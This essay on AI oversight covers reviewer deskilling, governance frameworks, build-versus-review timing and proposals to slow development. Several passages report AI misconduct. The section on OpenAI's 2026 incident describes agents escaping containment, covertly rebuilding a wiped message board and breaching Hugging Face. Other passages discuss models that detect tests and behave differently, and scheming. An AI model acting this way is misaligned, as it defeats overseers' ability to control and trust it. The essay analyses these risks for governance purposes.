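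Qi and Wang did not test their mathematical model in an experiment, but they cite evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools and still believed the tools had saved them time.

Rare errors also give reviewers less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a reliability paradox, in which a more reliable AI provides fewer failures to learn from. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ how much a reviewer learns from working through a failure, and γ how much skill the reviewer loses on a case left to the AI. The reviewer's skill holds steady only if the share of cases the reviewer actively works on is at least

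γ/(φπ + γ).

If a reviewer loses a twentieth as much skill from each case left to the AI as they gain from each failure, then to maintain their skill they have to work on 50% of cases when the AI fails 5% of the time, 83% when it fails 1% of the time and 98% when it fails 0.1% of the time. The paper estimates that a department's radiologists would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI. That would remove most of the reason for buying it.

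These figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from failures. According to the paper, the paradox persists as long as a correct output teaches less than a failure, but its size depends heavily on how much less. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the required share in the example is about 9% at all three failure rates. A hospital should therefore find out how much its staff learn from ordinary checking before it decides how much unaided work they need.

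### Institutions that assume comparable minds

Pay and practice can't help reviewers who can't follow the AI's reasoning at all. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption while everyone involved was human.

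Rost tests an imaginary arrangement in which a superintelligent AI system holds a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits the system's authority, and people can override or dissolve the system and must periodically vote to renew it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The test has six dimensions, and failing any one of them makes the arrangement inadequate.

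| Dimension | Requirement | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | People can see what the system does, make it justify itself and impose consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest the system's power over them | Fails, and needs new theory |
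| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Government keeps working if the system breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because people will hand more tasks to a system that does one task better than any human institution. Each transfer may be democratic and sensible, yet together they leave local governments with little to decide. Legal limits on the system's role, enforced by an independent body, could slow this. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Using several systems that check one another might fix that.

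Rost doesn't think better design can repair the other two failures, of legitimacy and non-domination. Legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can assess, and Rost distinguishes secret reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. The developer of COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, keeps its reasoning secret, and disclosure would solve that. But people might be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even with full access to it. Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A right to overrule the system doesn't make people free in this sense if nobody can exercise it.

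Rost also finds that safeguards which normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. If nobody can evaluate an AI system, people can't assess its explanations, question it usefully or know when to impose a penalty. Combining these safeguards would then add little protection, just as adding reviewers who make the same errors does.

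The argument is somewhat circular, as Rost acknowledges, because an authority whose reasoning nobody can follow is bound to fail a test that requires people to follow its reasoning. Rost replies that the framework isn't rigged, since it gives varied results for existing institutions. Those results show that the framework can tell institutions apart, but the legitimacy result still follows largely from how Rost defines the case. Rost's more useful contribution is to sort the failures by whether engineers, institutional designers or philosophers would have to solve them. The argument concerns an AI system that governs people. A coding agent whose work a company checks holds no public authority, so Rost's points about accountability and corrigibility apply to it more directly than those about legitimacy.

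### How existing governance scores

A companion study, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), rates real arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of the same six dimensions. The table lists the arrangements in order of increasing capability gap, with the number of dimensions rated strained or failing for each.

| Arrangement | Strained or failing (of 6) |
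|---|---|
| Risk scores in US sentencing | 3 |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The increase towards the bottom fits the theory, but weaker institutions could explain it more simply. The FDA can recall a product by law, while voluntary commitments have no outside enforcement. Rost says the sample can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of capable AI systems, and offers the patterns only as hypotheses. One person designed the framework and gave every rating.

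Rost also concludes that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which would make sense if the first two depend on understanding the system. The evidence for this is thin. Legitimacy and non-domination are each strained or failing in four of the five arrangements, compared with three for resilience and two for corrigibility. Legitimacy is already strained for sentencing scores, and a capability gap can't explain that, because COMPAS predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do.

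The comparison with nuclear inspection is stronger evidence of a difference in kind. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as what they inspect. A test can show that an AI model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a model also detects when it is being tested and behaves differently, even full access to its weights and training logs may not reveal what it will do in use.

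Rost's most practical finding is an FDA rule that lets a manufacturer agree in advance on the changes it may make to an AI device after approval. Any change outside those limits requires a new review. AI companies could set similar limits for their models, provided that someone outside the company enforces them.

### Trusting what nobody can follow

People already depend on reasoning they can't follow. Few patients, for example, can evaluate an oncologist's choice of drug. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that such dependence is rational because experts examine one another's work. In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed signs that help an outsider choose between experts, including how well they answer their rivals, whether other experts agree with them, how often they have been right, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

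Rost replies that these signs need a community of comparable experts, which the most advanced AI systems lack, and that an AI system builds its record largely on tests it can learn to game. This is too sweeping. Overseers can use models from rival companies to criticise each other, although the models' shared errors make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. AI systems also build a record in ordinary use, where people can see whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers. But that record is poor evidence of how likely rare disasters are, or of whether a system would behave differently once it had more power.

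An overseer can sometimes judge an AI's answer without understanding how the AI found it and without a record to rely on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. Mathematicians use this approach to test whether large numbers are prime. A number that isn't prime passes one round of a standard random test at most a quarter of the time, so it passes ten rounds less than once in a million. In a conversation, the AI's answers can influence which question comes next, so the limit on each check has to hold whatever came before it. The method works only for questions that have such checks, and nobody has one for whether a policy is fair.

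Better AI helpers can also increase the overseer's capacity, whereas Rost describes a gap that widens because that capacity "stays roughly where it was". In the model by Engels and colleagues, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the two sides, and in three of their four games Guards (the overseers) gained more from extra capability than Houdinis (the overseen systems) did. But the overseer would need trustworthy helpers nearly as capable as the overseen system. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, AI help made people worse at catching the AI's own mistakes, so a more capable helper could leave its user more dependent on it.

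Better AI helpers for overseers would do less for legitimacy. If one AI system confirms that another's decision is sound, citizens still have to trust the first system, and a simple explanation written for them may not give the real reasons. Rost therefore suggests restricting AI systems whose reasoning people can't follow to areas where people can judge the results. For example, a hospital could accept a drug that an AI system designed through reasoning no chemist can follow, because a trial would show whether patients recover. But the hospital could not use a trial to check an AI system's judgment that one group of patients should wait longer than another.

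## When development outruns the time needed to check

Most reliable checks take time, and their results are useful only if they arrive while someone can still change the decision. A clinical trial, for example, can take years to show whether patients recover.

Control theory treats oversight as a feedback loop in which someone observes a system, compares it with what they intended, and intervenes when the two differ. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies. They argue that the people in charge keep their formal authority but lose control in practice if a system changes faster than they can understand it, challenge it and act.

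Suppose a hospital needs three weeks to confirm a fault in its dosing software, a week to decide what to do and a day to stop the release. That is quick enough if the developer ships a new version every quarter. If the developer ships one every two weeks, it will have replaced the faulty version twice by then, and all three versions may have the fault.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish two numbers, or clocks, for each new generation of their most capable systems. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to review what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The review's contents are fixed before it starts, so the team can finish it even though they may never fully understand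 the system.

A company builds up review debt when it carries unresolved findings about one generation into the next. Whether this is happening matters more than the ratio of development time to review time, and no particular ratio marks the loss of control. Debt can build up even when reviews are quick. If each review finds four serious problems and engineers resolve three of them before the next training run, the company will have five unresolved problems after five generations.

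The company would therefore also publish a rule, fixed in advance, for what it must finish before its next major step. The rule might require it to complete certain tests, investigate every serious incident, and either resolve each remaining uncertainty or have someone explicitly accept it. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading at a price level they chose when markets were calm. In an older example, quarantined ships waited outside the harbour for forty days because checking them for disease took longer than the voyage.

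A company can publish the clocks and the rule without anyone else's agreement, but a binding duty to stop, like the supervisor's power to halt work, would need a contract among several companies.

### A backlog of unreviewed generations

Suppose a company finishes a new generation every three months, and a single team needs five months to review each. The team starts on the first generation as soon as it is ready and reviews the rest in order.

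| Months after the first generation | Generations finished | Reviews finished | Generations without a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 36 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

The backlog grows by 1/3 − 1/5 of a generation a month, or 1.6 generations a year. The wait for results also grows, from 5 months for the first generation to 23 months for the tenth. By the time the company learns the result for the tenth, it has finished seven more generations.

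A second team would clear the backlog, because two teams can complete a review every two and a half months. But each result would still arrive five months after the company finished the system. By then the next generation would be two months old and the one after it nearly complete. To get the results for one generation before finishing the next, the company has to shorten the review, start it earlier or build more slowly.

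A completion rule slows development. If the company may not release a generation until the single team has reviewed the previous one, it can release one every five months. If it may not start training the next generation until the review is complete, the interval becomes eight months. The stricter rule adds three months per generation, but it lets engineers use the findings when they design the next system.

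### How a company could game the clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the clocks as soon as anything depends on them. A company could start the building clock late by calling its first two months of training an experiment, and so get two months ahead of a rule that forbids training. This also makes the build look faster, so a company that only wanted a better-looking comparison between building and checking times would instead start the clock early. It could count three months of planning as part of the build and report that building takes six months and checking five.

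The review is easier to manipulate. A team that doesn't understand the system can declare its work complete, or the company can define "complete" narrowly enough to exclude the awkward questions.

Even the word "generation" is open to interpretation. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. A company in that position would need one review if it counted the models as a single generation and four if it counted each separately.

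The proposed defence is to have an independent supervisor time both development and review, store the raw logs, time each stage of development separately and publish any change to the counting rules. An outside body would define in advance what counts as a complete review, much as medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial. Somebody must still judge whether the company has met the conditions, and accurate timings don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

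### Two months from the first sign to an explanation

OpenAI's 2026 incident, in which its agents broke out of their test environment, shows how long checking can take even when a company has full access to its own systems. According to a September brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, about two months later.

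The agents adapted much faster. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new message board within days of the evaluations restarting.

The final stage was slow too. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says OpenAI did not detect it for days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. On 21 July, ten days after the attack began, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

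Some of the delay since May was perhaps hard to avoid, because odd network traffic usually has an innocent cause and engineers can't treat every instance as an emergency. One incident also isn't enough to tell how long such delays normally last. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the time between the first important sign and an adequate assessment, which any company could do for every incident. The UN panel warned more broadly that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

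### How fast AI research is speeding up

Review debt will grow faster if AI shortens the time to build. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* includes these figures and says that by September OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

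The share of the work that AI does is different from how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The work that people still do limits the pace, and careful checking is part of that work, so a company in a hurry has a growing reason to cut the checking.

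Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that humans remained involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, gives the internal figures behind this. By September, AI had made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add code to the shared version) needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

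On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to faster launches. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself.

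Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful since the data in the October report were collected, or it may help a great deal with parts of the work without yet speeding up the whole. The report is stronger evidence about its own period because it was an assessment of the question, while the interview was partly about a successful run of products. Published build times for each generation would help settle this.

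Outside measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) repeated its trial of programmers working with and without AI. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. The study may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most, so METR concluded that AI probably speeds programmers up but that the size of the effect is unclear.

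Tests can also fall behind the systems they measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone doubles about every four months, down from every seven. At that rate, task length grows 2.4-fold during a five-month review, so the findings may describe abilities that the company's newest system has already surpassed. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which The Decoder reports was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

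Companies' own assessments can be weak as well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little information about overall risk because of its sample size and question framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

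### Oversight that a safety case took for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming AI would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacked at least one.

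The requirement for such stealth rested on the claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. If ordinary checks stop all but the most skilled saboteurs, an AI under similar checks would have to be as skilled as those saboteurs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no formal threat modelling, case studies or other empirical evidence for this claim, and called it "an intuitive analogy".

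The reviewers also found counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed was enough to cause the damage, without any stealth. The examples show that the safety case relied on oversight whose strength nobody had demonstrated, though they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

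The safety case also omitted what evidence would invalidate it, even though it depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve. A completion rule could fix this by requiring each safety case to include an expiry condition, such as a test score above which the company must write a new safety case.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months and appeared in April 2026. By October, Google was releasing Gemini 4. The same six people could have worked the same hours in about three weeks if they had been full-time, though some steps have to wait for others. How long a check takes may therefore depend largely on how many reviewers someone is willing to pay for. But these reviewers had little contact with the company and no access to its internal safety documents, and a review with full access would have had more to examine.

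### Slowing development

The most direct response is to slow development. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that US law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one.

If the company in the example couldn't start its next generation until the hold ended, a 60-day hold would lengthen the interval between generations from three months to five, and a 90-day hold to six. One team could then keep up, and with the longer hold it would finish each review a month before the next generation was ready. The benefit shrinks if developers start work with an older model during the hold. A fixed hold also ends on schedule even if the review is unfinished, unlike a rule that extends the hold until the review is complete.

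*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the basic argument for slowing down, which is that making each stage of AI safe takes time, and a civilisation that doesn't get enough of it will fail. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, most emphasises "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down if evidence shows it is necessary. Someone who doubts the danger could still support this, because it requires less sacrifice than stopping.

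ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that some critics argue large companies want strict rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller rivals and open-source projects can't. Even if the motive is commercial, the checks may still be necessary.

Carlsmith identifies a harder problem, which is that governments can't easily monitor research into better algorithms. They can restrict computing power because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. But if a secret project has a tenth of the computing power it needs, and better algorithms halve that need every year, it will have enough after about 3.3 years. A slowdown could therefore last only a limited time even if every known data centre complied.

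Countries may also find it easier to agree to stop than on when to continue. To approve the next step, international inspectors might need to examine algorithms that each country wants to keep secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile bases, but inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build better ones. Carlsmith also warns that restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that don't hold back.

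The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic wants a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide before AI can build itself. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Unless code review has sped up equally, each line gets less human attention, even without a new generation of models.

### Speeding up the checks with AI

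If AI makes building faster, it might make checking faster too. The company in the example would have to automate more than 40% of its five-month review to finish in under three months, assuming the automated part takes almost no time. It could automate tasks such as searching for ways to make a model misbehave, running standard tests and reading long logs.

To slow the growth of the backlog, AI has to speed up checking more than building. If it halved both, cutting building time to a month and a half and review to two and a half months, the backlog would grow by 3.2 generations a year instead of 1.6.

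Checking may gain less from AI than development does, since AI is easiest to train on work with clear signs of success. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validation as the new bottleneck in science as AI agents produce more ideas. This bottleneck slows AI developers too, but they mainly need to know whether a change made the model more capable. It is harder to tell whether the change also made the model more deceptive. AI reviewers that make the same mistakes as the builder could also finish quickly and find nothing. Carlsmith thinks automated safety research would help a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but adds that the AI systems doing it will also need enough time.

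A law could also be written to take effect only once cheap automated checks are available. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) describes such an "automatability trigger" for a hypothetical ban on exporting models with certain risky capabilities. The ban would start only once an AI system could determine whether a model was covered for at most $10,000 per model, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. This would spare small companies a large expense and avoid regulating too early.

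The idea assumes that AI too weak to automate compliance is also less dangerous. AI abilities are uneven, so a model could become good at breaking into computers before any model was good at judging which models have that ability. The law would then take effect too late. LawAI also concedes that the current wording would let an official who opposed the law delay it by not declaring the condition met.

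### Building legal powers in advance

Governments also respond slowly. In July 2026, GDN Online reported the UN panel's warning that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but that it is hard for the evidence to keep pace with the technology. If a legislature waits a year for evidence and takes another year to pass a law, the company in the example will have finished eight more generations.

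"Radical optionality", a strategy that LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose, is meant to avoid that wait. Governments would hold back from heavy regulation now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal authority they might need later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years;
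- nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring;
- a technology this important to national security will need some government oversight;
- building the capacity to govern it will take years.

The fourth assumption matters most here, because governments could safely wait if they were able to create a skilled inspectorate in a few months. But recruiting people who can review the most advanced systems probably takes much longer, and the EU has already delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly because technical standards weren't ready.

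In August 2026, after the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more information about how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond. GovAI's proposals go further and include auditors inside companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments. Mandatory reporting would be a good place to start, because it costs little and would show whether the stronger powers are needed.

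Powers held in reserve help only if someone uses them in time. Winter and Bullock's approach gives a government the option to act but doesn't specify what evidence should make it act. A government could combine this approach with a completion rule, so that officials don't have to decide during an emergency how much unfinished review is too much.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

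In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and reject the premise that institutions are in a race. New methods may arrive quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations take decades to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines.

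Safety slows adoption further. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing because they couldn't let an unsafe car learn from crashes. Hospitals had reason for similar caution, since a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024, now more than two years old, in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

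They think institutions can adapt, as stock markets did by adding curbs after the sudden 2010 crash. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Experts disagree about the pace of development. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect AI research to accelerate rapidly, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

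The argument is stronger for organisations that buy AI than for the companies that build it, because those companies adopt their own models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during internal training and tests, before any customer had to decide whether to adopt them.

A hospital can refuse to use a new model until an independent team has reviewed it. In the example with two teams, the hospital's models would always be at least five months old, a small sacrifice for safer dosing software. A developer gives up much more by waiting, because it wants to use its newest model to build the next one.
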